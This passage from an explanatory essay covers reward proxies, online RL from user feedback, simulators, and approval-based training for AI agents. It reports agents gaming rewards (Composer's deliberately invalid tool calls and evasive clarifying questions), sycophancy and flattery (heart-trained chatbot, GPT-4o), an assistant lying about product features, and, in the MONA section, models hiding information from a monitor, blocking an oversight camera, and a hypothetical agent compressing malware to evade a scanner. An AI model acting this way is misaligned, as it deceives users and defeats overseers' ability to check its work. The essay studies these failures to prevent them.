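American mortgage lending shows what can happen when people's pay depends on a set of predictors. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime loans (those to riskier borrowers) that lenders sold to investors grew from about 30% to almost 85%. The investors saw only recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house). A loan officer might also learn that the borrower's job was insecure, but this no longer affected the price of the loan. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that lenders therefore stopped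 collecting such information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost half by 2006.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. Borrowers with the same credit score had become riskier because lenders no longer turned away people whose problems were missing from the records. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that lenders had a reason to favour loans that looked good on the reported variables even when unreported ones suggested a higher risk.

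Refitting the model every year only reduced the underprediction for loans made in 2006 from 25.5 percentage points to 15.1. Even this overstates the improvement a lender could have achieved, because the refit used two years of repayment records for loans made in 2005, which no lender had in 2006. When Rajan and colleagues also gave the model the later change in house prices, which nobody could have known, the error fell to 6.1 points.

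Changing incentives may not be the whole explanation. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied millions of mortgages made from 2004 to 2016. Default models, including machine learning ones, also failed on loans made after 2008, when this kind of private securitisation had almost disappeared. They blame ordinary drift, in which the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and later economic shocks changes. But drift can't easily explain why Rajan and colleagues found larger prediction errors from 2003 onwards for loans with little documentation than for fully documented loans, although the two kinds were concentrated in much the same areas. A loan officer's private knowledge matters most for loans with little documentation. Both causes probably contributed, and a failed prediction doesn't by itself show which one was responsible.

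The lenders were like an agent rewarded on an index, since they earned more by scoring well on the predictors. Much of the damage came from work they left undone. Similarly, a buyer rewarded on next week's orders could stop warning chefs about shortages if those warnings keep customers for years but don't affect the next order.

### Training on users' reactions

Some companies already train deployed language models on early signals from users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described two such systems in 2025 and 2026. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and zero for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion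 earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, those figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions, so most of the benefit was fewer unwanted ones.

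Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests before releasing the new version. In a live comparison, the agent's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. A five-hour cycle keeps both policy staleness and reward staleness low, but a gap remains between a user's reaction and the eventual value of the code.

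Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

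Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done complain, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. This seems right for failures that users notice quickly, and Composer's users currently respond within an hour. But a user can be happy with code that has a security hole nobody finds for months. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge finished work. A finished program can still hide such a flaw, though.

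*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions. The researchers chose hearts because they wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and correlated with users coming back. A ten-point increase in the share of first-day messages that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts.

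Giving predicted hearts a small weight in training raised real hearts by 9.7%, and three times that weight raised them by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much optimisation, the chatbot began ending its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart when they end a friendly conversation.

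The effect on users coming back may be tiny. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so a 28% rise adds roughly 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return and the relationship were linear, the odds of returning would rise by about 0.02%.

OpenAI withdrew a model after a similar change. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, for example by validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. The ratings may not be the only cause, because the update included other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the model although some expert testers thought it seemed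 slightly off. A trial that measures whether users like the answers can't reveal that the model has learned to please them too much.

### Choosing a proxy

The wholesaler's trainer could choose a proxy as follows:

1. Start with an early version of the outcome itself, such as the profit on a restaurant's orders over the next two weeks. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together found this hard to beat in most cases. It works badly when the outcome is a rare, one-off event, or when revenue now comes at the expense of revenue later. The trainer should then add signals for the effects it misses.
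2. For each signal, work out how the agent could raise it without improving the outcome. One of the experts gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity after 7 days and after 60, and then sends users a notification every 7 days. The buyer could get the same effect with a discount that moves next month's order into this week. Signals that the agent can produce by itself should be left out.
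3. Estimate the link from signal to outcome using experiments where possible. An index needs at least as many long experiments as it has signals, so a trainer with three experiments shouldn't use ten signals. The experiments should also involve the same kind of action, because an index learned from short deliveries may be useless for price changes.
4. Test the index on the past, using only the outcomes that had arrived by each date. This shows how much it would have suffered from earlier drift.
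5. Give the proxy a limited weight, and keep separate rewards or fixed rules for things it doesn't measure.

Noise can make a useless signal look good in the experiments. If one group happens to include more growing restaurants, its early and late orders will both be higher, even if the action did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy in which each experiment's customers are randomly split into two halves. The trainer measures the effect on the signal in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other, so the same chance difference can't influence both.

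### When to retire it

Even a well-chosen proxy needs checking against real outcomes, and the check has to use the agent's own actions, because those are the ones training has selected. Each time a week's decisions mature, the trainer calculates a residual for every case, which is the outcome minus the prediction:

r = y − μ(s, x)

If surrogacy and comparability hold, the average residual is close to zero for every action. If it has moved by the same amount for all of them, the market has probably changed, and the trainer should refit the index on recent outcomes. A difference between actions is more serious, because

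true difference = predicted difference + difference in average residuals

In the discount example, the average residual is zero without the offer and −15 points with it. The predicted gain was 8 points, so the true effect is 8 − 15 = −7 points.

A workable rule is to stop using the proxy when the difference in residuals is at least two standard errors from zero and large enough to cancel the predicted advantage. With 100 restaurants in each group, the standard error is about six points, so the discount would fail the test. Proving that the discount drives customers away would take about 300 restaurants in each group. The trainer shouldn't wait for that proof, because the agent will keep making offers in the meantime.

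The residuals can mislead if the buyer offers discounts mainly to restaurants that already seem unhappy for reasons missing from the records. The buyer can avoid this by making a small share of the offers at random.

The trainer can't check the proxy until the final outcome arrives, and should therefore limit how much the buyer's behaviour can change between checks. After retiring the proxy, the trainer also has to restore a version of the buyer from before the failed cohort, or the buyer will keep offering discounts that no longer earn it any reward.

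## Bringing consequences forward with simulators, replay and judges

The wholesaler's trainer can also avoid the wait by simulating the business or by having somebody judge each order on the morning the agent places it. The reward then depends on what the simulator's builders or the judge expect the restaurants to do, rather than on what the restaurants eventually do. Those expectations can be wrong from the start or go out of date.

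### A simulated wholesaler

In November 2026, Bansal and colleagues released SMB Bench, a simulator in which a language model does the buying for a fresh-food wholesaler for ninety days. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts. The model starts a new conversation every morning, so it remembers only what it wrote in its notebook. It can also set shortfall cover, a standing instruction to buy any items missing from an account's order on the local market, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Without cover, the account gets an incomplete delivery and 5% compensation.

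Each of six simulated businesses goes through the quarter under three conditions. In normal quarters, short deliveries have no effect on later orders. In customer-loss quarters, accounts that get short deliveries gradually order less, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce an account's volume with the wholesaler by two-thirds. In supplier-shock quarters, customers react the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The records on the first morning are identical in all three conditions, so the agent can identify the condition only from what happens afterward.

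The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter. To stop agents from neglecting customers near the end, the grader deducts an estimate of four weeks' lost orders, so part of the reward is a forecast even in a simulator.

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models through all 18 combinations three times each. Five runs failed for technical reasons, leaving 859 valid quarters. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which always orders enough from the cheapest supplier to fill the accounts' orders, last until the next delivery and leave a day and a half of spare stock.

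| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Customer loss or supplier shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest) | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

A scripted program that followed wholesalers' usual practices, including cover for every account from the first day, made $10,795. A solver given future events in advance made $16,923.

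Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the fixed rule came almost entirely from normal quarters, where short deliveries have no delayed effect. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra did better than the rule when customers reacted to short deliveries, but mostly because they protected accounts early. By day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, Gemini was covering every account and GPT-6 Astra was covering 93.5% of account products. An agent that protects accounts from the start can therefore get the same score as one that learns from losing customers.

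### Noticing a problem and acting on it

For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues compared what the agents wrote with what they did. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters. In 69 of those (21.4%), the agents connected falling orders to their own short deliveries. In 12 (3.7%), they also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of writing this down. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it within three mornings. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it didn't turn on cover until day 71.

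The 3.7% somewhat understates how well the agents did, because the 323 quarters include some where an agent had covered most accounts early and had little left to correct. But even in the 69 quarters when an agent identified the cause, it acted in time in only 17%.

Agents also failed to act on their own forecasts. In 136 cases an agent wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Bansal and colleagues also took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should order more of a product. The agents had followed their notes in only eight. The simulator can return to any earlier morning, so the researchers went back and placed the orders that the notes called for. This raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

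The matched quarters also showed that some apparent learning from customer losses wasn't real. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of account products under cover by 13.2 percentage points in customer-loss quarters, but by 25.6 points in normal quarters, where it lost no customers. None of the 15 models that Bansal and colleagues tracked this way showed a clearly larger rise in customer-loss quarters. A trainer watching a real business would see only one of the two figures and could mistake the rise for a response to the losses.

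In one run, Gemini 4 Argon did learn from its results. It covered two of its six accounts on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the other four, whose orders had fallen by almost half, and covered those four the same morning. It had in effect run an experiment by leaving some accounts uncovered, which an agent that treats every customer alike can't do.

### Training from replayed mornings

Bansal and colleagues also used the simulator for training. They trained on four of the businesses, chose their settings on the fifth and kept the sixth for a final test.

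Two simpler methods failed. The first rewarded single decisions about restocking onions after a shortage. The reward rose during training, but profit over the full ninety days fell. Onion orders share a truck, a storeroom and a bank balance with everything else the buyer needs, and the reward didn't account for that. The second method trained a model to copy 65,235 actions from 44 of the most profitable runs. In 17 of 24 test runs, the model failed before the end of the quarter, usually because it wrote a command incorrectly. The records contained the earlier models' actions but not their private reasoning, which may be why copying them worked badly.

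In the method they settled on, the simulator repeats a recorded quarter up to a morning between day 60 and day 85. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, then takes over and plays the rest of the quarter four times. Demand, prices and other chance events follow the same random draws in all four attempts and in the original run, so differences in profit come from the buyer's decisions, which can't be isolated this way in a real business.

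An attempt gets a reward R of 1 if it ends with more profit than the original run, and 0 if it doesn't. With R̄ for the average reward of the four attempts, the weight of each attempt in the update is approximately

A = (R − R̄) / R̄

If only one of the four attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of +3 and the others get −1 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, they don't affect the update.

Rewarding profit in dollars worked less well, because an attempt that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000. If three attempts lose $20,000 each and the fourth crashes, each of the three beats the average of the other three attempts by $15,000, so training reinforces all three money-losing attempts. Over four updates from the same starting points, the share of attempts that reached the end of the quarter fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards but stayed at 94% or above with the yes-or-no reward.

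After four updates, which cost about $600 in computing, the researchers ran the trained and untrained versions through 12 quarters each on the sixth business:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognition of the effects of empty shelves, in its reasoning | 84.7% | 85.6% |

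The trained agent was much steadier than the untrained version. In the untrained version's worst quarter, a customer placed one normal order for onions after a short delivery. The agent wrongly concluded that cover wasn't worth its price and, over two days, issued 31 instructions to cancel it.

The gain in profit is uncertain. It averaged $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from a decrease of about $700 to an increase of about $3,700. On the fifth business, the trained version was ahead by $1,203 only because one untrained run crashed and received a fixed score of −$25,000. Among completed quarters, the untrained version did better.

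The training also didn't teach the agent that short deliveries drive customers away. The test instructions told both versions to cover every account from the first morning, a rule the researchers had worked out from the training businesses' records. Training made the agent follow the rule more consistently. Better instructions had a larger effect. On the fifth business, they moved the untrained model from an average loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, partly because fewer runs broke down.

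Consistent protection then created a new problem. The trained agent spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. It held less than a day's stock on average, although deliveries took 1.3 days. This was probably partly because, under another of the researchers' rules, the agent was supposed to stock only what it could sell before the shop cut the price. The shop cut the price of 12 of the 20 products after two days, although they stay usable for at least a week. In 5 of the 12 quarters, the agent ran short of cash and some of the cover failed. Training had never started before day 60, so the agent had not practised building up stock in the first weeks of a quarter.

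All this evidence comes from one kind of simulated business, and the final test used only one example of it. The researchers also selected conditions whose delayed effects were large. They left out a general fall in demand because it did too little damage, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can distinguish customers it drove away from customers it lost to a recession.

Most businesses have no simulator that can return to an earlier day. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from an action's immediate effects, which requires neither a reward nor a long wait. Starting from situations in an expert's records, the agent tries several actions of its own and observes what each one leads to, such as an error message after it enters an invalid date. In one version, it learns to predict these results before it learns to imitate the expert.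 In another, it learns from written explanations of why the expert's action was better. Both versions beat plain imitation in eight test environments. But the method would still miss a delayed outcome, such as a restaurant leaving its supplier weeks after a short delivery, because the immediate result is only a delivery note.

### How a simulator goes out of date

Bansal and colleagues fitted walk-in demand to a public dataset of fresh-food sales and wrote the rules for how accounts react to shortages. Those rules stay the same no matter how many quarters the agent plays. If a competitor opened near the real wholesaler, the simulated restaurants would keep reacting as before, and more training would only make the agent better suited to the old market.

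Simulated rewards arrive at once, but they can be based on older evidence than real rewards. Suppose the trainer updates the simulated customers every 90 days, using real results that take 60 days to arrive. The newest evidence in the simulator is 60 days old just after an update and 150 days old just before the next one. An agent trained directly on real results would learn from evidence about 60 days old throughout.

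Some parts of a simulator are easier to keep current than others. The trainer can load this morning's stock and suppliers' quotes, since only the customers' reactions take months to measure. The trainer can also simulate changes before they happen. On the day the competitor announces its opening, the trainer can raise the share of restaurants that leave after a short delivery from 2% to 10%, weeks before real outcomes from that market exist. But 10% is a guess, and the agent will learn behavior that suits that rate even if it's wrong.

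Training across a range of guesses is safer. In the earlier example, short-shipping gains $200 on average when 2% of restaurants leave and loses $200 when 10% do. If half of the simulated quarters use the 2% rate and half use the 10% rate, an agent that can't tell them apart gains nothing on average by short-shipping. An agent that works out the rate from its records and short-ships only in the 2% quarters gains an average of $100 per delivery across all quarters, and it could work out the new rate the same way when the real market changes.

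SMB Bench shows how difficult that skill is. Its quarters look identical at the start, and the models seldom changed course for the right reason. A fixed rule avoids the difficulty but loses money whenever it doesn't suit the conditions. On the fifth business, the researchers told the untrained model to cover every account and to limit its stock. Average profit rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and fell by $9,346 in normal ones.

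### Showing raters what happens next

A simulator can also inform a human judge. People who rate a chatbot usually do so as soon as the conversation ends, so their ratings depend on how well they expect things to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in which raters see simulated consequences of the advice before they rate it.

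The main experiment used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant which of three products has it. The customer's true benefit is zero for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. If the product has the feature, the benefit is the lowest price among the products that have it, divided by the price paid. A large language model played the customers, simulated what happened after each purchase and gave the ratings.

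An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers by misleading them, for example by telling them that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. With Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and both measures on a scale from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
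| The same, simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The researchers also tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on simulated hindsight. Right after the conversation, participants rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once participants found out whether the product met their needs, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Participants regretted 64% of purchases made with the first version and 23% of those made with the second.

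Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help. The simulator doesn't have to see the conversation, and without it, the simulator's mistakes are unrelated to what the assistant said, so the assistant can't learn to exploit them. The small model's results support this, since its simulations were less accurate but using them still removed most of the harm.

The argument covers persuasion but not outdated beliefs. Suppose the wholesaler's trainer shows raters a simulation in which 2% of restaurants leave after a short delivery, when the true figure is now 10%. Short deliveries look harmless in every simulation, so the raters approve of them without any persuasion from the buyer, and training makes them more common. The shopping experiment avoided this problem because its simulator only had to establish whether a product had a listed feature, not predict how customers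 would behave months later.

A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N steps. As a share of the largest possible difference in benefit between two answers, it is at most

γ^(N+1)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If each week counts for 10% less than the previous week, stopping after ten weeks could misstate the difference by up to 31% of that maximum, and stopping after 26 weeks by about 6%. The proof assumes that the weeks before the cut-off are correct. In a changing market, a longer simulation leaves less out but relies more on old assumptions.

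### Judging each step in advance

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) go further and leave the agent's outcomes out of the reward. They designed the method to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want. They especially wanted to prevent hacks that take several steps, where an early action looks harmless and raises the reward only later. The method also removes the wait for late results, although that wasn't its purpose.

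In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. In MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, it maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later events don't affect the reward for this step. The agent can still act with the long term in mind, but only in ways that the overseer understands and approves of.

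For the wholesale buyer, r_I might be the $300 that a short delivery saves, and r_A might be the overseer's estimate of the business it puts at risk. If the overseer expects 10% of restaurants to leave, r_A is −$500 and the total is −$200. The trainer can calculate that total the same morning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which it had to run against its own tests. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct, not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training produced simple tests that almost any program would pass. Measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, measured reward was lower and the programs were better.
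- **Deciding on loans.** A model summarised each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor almost never caught. With MONA it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.
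- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with one box and then push in both. With MONA it pushed in one.

In a further test, they based the approval on consequences. After each loan summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the reward for the summary. The hints about nationality returned because they led the frozen copy to more profitable decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. They rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The overseer's own prediction is among the safest, simulated outcomes are less safe, and using real outcomes turns the method back into ordinary reinforcement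 learning.

The drawback of this safety is that the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. In theory, how much performance is lost depends entirely on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A equals the true future value under the best possible policy, the agent's policy is also the best possible. If r_A instead equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

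A learned judge can be far less effective than a perfect overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid world and replaced the perfect overseer with trained models. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to none with either perfect approval or the best learned judge. But the agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases with perfect approval and in only 11.9% with the learned judge. These were small pilot runs, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. The lack of hacking with the learned judge may partly reflect how rarely that agent did anything useful.

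MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, so an agent can still earn approval by describing a bad order persuasively. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on existing systems, because developers could still usually detect and correct reward hacking.

### Real results or foresight

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue instead for rewarding agents on the actual consequences of their actions. When experts rate an action without seeing its consequences, which they call "prejudgement", the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. They would reward a health assistant on its user's heart rate and sleep, or a language tutor on exam results. People's opinions can still count if they come afterwards, as when someone reports how a cake tasted instead of judging the recipe.

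Silver and Sutton also see learning from results as a safety advantage in a changing world. A fixed system can become badly adapted when equipment fails or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas an agent that keeps learning can adjust by comparing its predictions with what happens and correcting them. The reward can change too. If users report dissatisfaction, the system can change the weights it gives to signals such as sleep and exercise. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene in an agent that acts by itself for long periods.

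Their essay reports no experiment on delayed results in a changing world. It treats slow results mainly as a limit on speed, and suggests that the time taken by steps such as drug trials could be a "natural brake" on self-improving AI. Delay is more harmful for the wholesaler, because an agent that keeps learning from stale rewards can do worse than one that stopped learning earlier.

Farquhar and colleagues object to rewarding real results because a capable agent can influence how people measure them. They imagine an agent that earns money for its owner and discovers online extortion. If a scanner catches the malicious code, and the trainer penalises only what the scanner finds while still rewarding profit, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn nothing extra, because it wouldn't make the plan look more useful to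 the overseer.

Judging in advance also helps when the world changes, although the argument for MONA is about oversight rather than drift. A judge who reads that a competitor is opening can start penalising short deliveries that day, before any restaurant has left. But if the judge misses the news, they will keep approving short deliveries, and under MONA the agent's own results can't correct the reward directly.

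The experiments support each side under different conditions. In the shopping study, raters judged in advance and knew only what the assistant told them, so the assistant learned to deceive them. In the loan study, the reward came from consequences, and the model found a hidden way to influence those consequences. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the shopping study and accept that hindsight may help with flattery, which takes only one step. They still prefer to judge in advance and prevent flattery in other ways, because judging in hindsight brings back multi-step hacks.

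The better choice for a task therefore depends on whether the judge has information the agent doesn't control, and whether the agent can interfere with how the outcome is measured. The wholesaler's trainer can check suppliers' prices and read the local news without asking the buyer, which makes judging in advance more reliable. The buyer could also distort its results, for instance by making deliveries look complete in the records. But it has little influence over whether a restaurant is still a customer a year later, so that outcome is worth using even though it comes late.

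The trainer can reward the agent on forecasts from a simulator or judge and use real outcomes to correct those forecasts. This resembles Silver and Sutton's idea of a world model that learns from its mistakes. It doesn't fully satisfy Farquhar and colleagues' condition, because the results of the agent's actions still affect its reward, though more slowly. The trainer can weaken this effect by correcting the forecasts with results that the agent didn't produce, such as the results of orders placed by staff.

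Large errors in a judge's predictions show up quickly once outcomes arrive. If a judge expects 2% of restaurants to leave after a short delivery, 100 short deliveries should lead to about two departures, and seven or more would occur by chance less than once in 200 such samples. Language model judges especially need this check because they have no information from after their training data ends unless someone supplies it. If that information comes mainly from the buyer's own reports, the judge is in the same position as the shoppers who relied on the assistant.

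A trainer can check the judge's predictions only for actions that the agent still takes. If the competitor closes after a year but the judge still expects 10% of restaurants to leave after a short delivery, it will keep penalising short deliveries. The agent will have stopped making them by then, so there will be no new results to show that the judge is wrong. A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses, since it never sees whether they would have repaid. To get new results, the trainer would have to arrange a few short deliveries to customers who can cope with them.

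## Allowing for changes the agent itself causes

Most of the drift described so far came from outside the business, when a competitor opened or a recession closed restaurants. But the buying agent also changes the market it works in, for example when its short deliveries drive restaurants away. The trainer needs to know which kind of change happened, because retraining works differently in each case. A competitor stays open whatever the agent does, so new data will eventually describe the market correctly. If the agent caused the change, retraining changes how it acts, which changes the market again.

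*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. If a crash-prediction model is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, the shift comes from outside. If its warnings lead drivers to brake in time, the model has changed its own data, and the change is a good one because it prevents crashes.

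### Stable and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions affect what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Let D(θ) be the data that result from using model θ, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss, or error, on case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

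PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. Finding the optimal point means comparing models on the data each would produce, while retraining compares them all on data from the model in use.

An invented lender with one decision, its interest rate r, shows the difference. Everybody accepts a free loan, nobody accepts one at 40%, and the share who accept falls steadily in between. The lender loses 2% of the money it lends to defaults, plus half a percentage point for every point of interest, because higher payments push more borrowers into default. Its profit for each dollar offered is

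(1 − r/0.40) × (r − loss rate)

A lender that treats the latest loss rate as a fact about its borrowers maximises this by setting r halfway between the loss rate and 40%. If r starts at 12%, the lender measures losses of 8% and raises r to 24%. Losses then rise to 14%, so it raises r to 27%, then to 27.75%, and eventually settles at 28%.

| | Stable point | Optimal point |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 28% | 22% |
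| Loss rate | 16% | 13% |
| Applicants who accept | 30% | 45% |
| Profit for each $100 offered | $3.60 | $4.05 |

At a rate of 28%, the lender's model predicts its losses perfectly, and nothing in its data suggests a lower rate. Even if the lender started at 22%, retraining would raise the rate, first to 26.5%.

An agent that offered borrowers different rates would learn to prefer 22% to 28%, because borrowers charged 22% would earn it more. This works as long as each borrower's behaviour depends only on their own rate. But if high average rates attract a competitor, every loan earns less by the same amount, whatever its rate. Group comparison subtracts the average reward, so this loss cancels out of the update and the agent doesn't learn to avoid causing it.

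### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's case, each retraining shrank the distance from 28% to a quarter of its previous value.

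If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle on a stable model. When a traffic app predicts a clear road, for example, so many drivers may take it that it jams. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, drivers stay away, and the road is clear again.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using real credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of the ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer, though this didn't change whether they would default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little, and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. Updating the model by one small step at a time also worked when reactions were weak, even though none of those runs met the stricter condition that guarantees success, so the conditions can be more demanding than necessary. They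 also require a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which language models don't have.

Retraining can settle on a poor model. The stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, but this distance can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one example in which stable points can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, and another in which retraining with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

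The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This excludes changes with outside causes and slow reactions, such as restaurants that leave weeks after a delivery. Delay can keep an agent from settling even when the world reacts mildly.

### Why late corrections overshoot

Let x(t) be the agent's error in round t, such as how far its price is above the most profitable one. Each round, the agent corrects a share c of the latest error it knows about, which is d rounds old:

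x(t + 1) = x(t) − c·x(t − d)

At the boundary between settling and failing to settle, the error swings forever at a constant size, as x(t) = cos(ωt) does. From one round to the next, it changes by

cos(ω(t + 1)) − cos(ωt) = −2 sin(ω/2)·sin(ωt + ω/2)

and the correction is

−c·cos(ωt − ωd) = −c·sin(ωt − ωd + π/2)

The two are equal in every round if c = 2 sin(ω/2) and ω/2 = π/2 − ωd. The second condition gives ω = π/(2d + 1), so the limit is

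c = 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1)))

The swings die out if the fraction of each error that the agent corrects is below this limit, and grow if it is above. Without delay the limit is 2, so the agent could correct 150% of each error and still settle. The limit falls to 1 with a delay of one round and to about 0.15 with a delay of ten.

Take an agent that sets the weekly price of a crate of tomatoes and gets its results ten weeks late. The most profitable price was $24, but in week 0 it falls to $20. The agent keeps charging $24 through week 10, because all its results still come from the old market. Then it begins to correct:

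| Share of the error corrected each week | Lowest price | Next peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Never below $20 | None |
| 10% | $17.80 in week 30 | $21.15 in week 55 |
| 30% | $9.36 in week 24 | $45.00 in week 42 |

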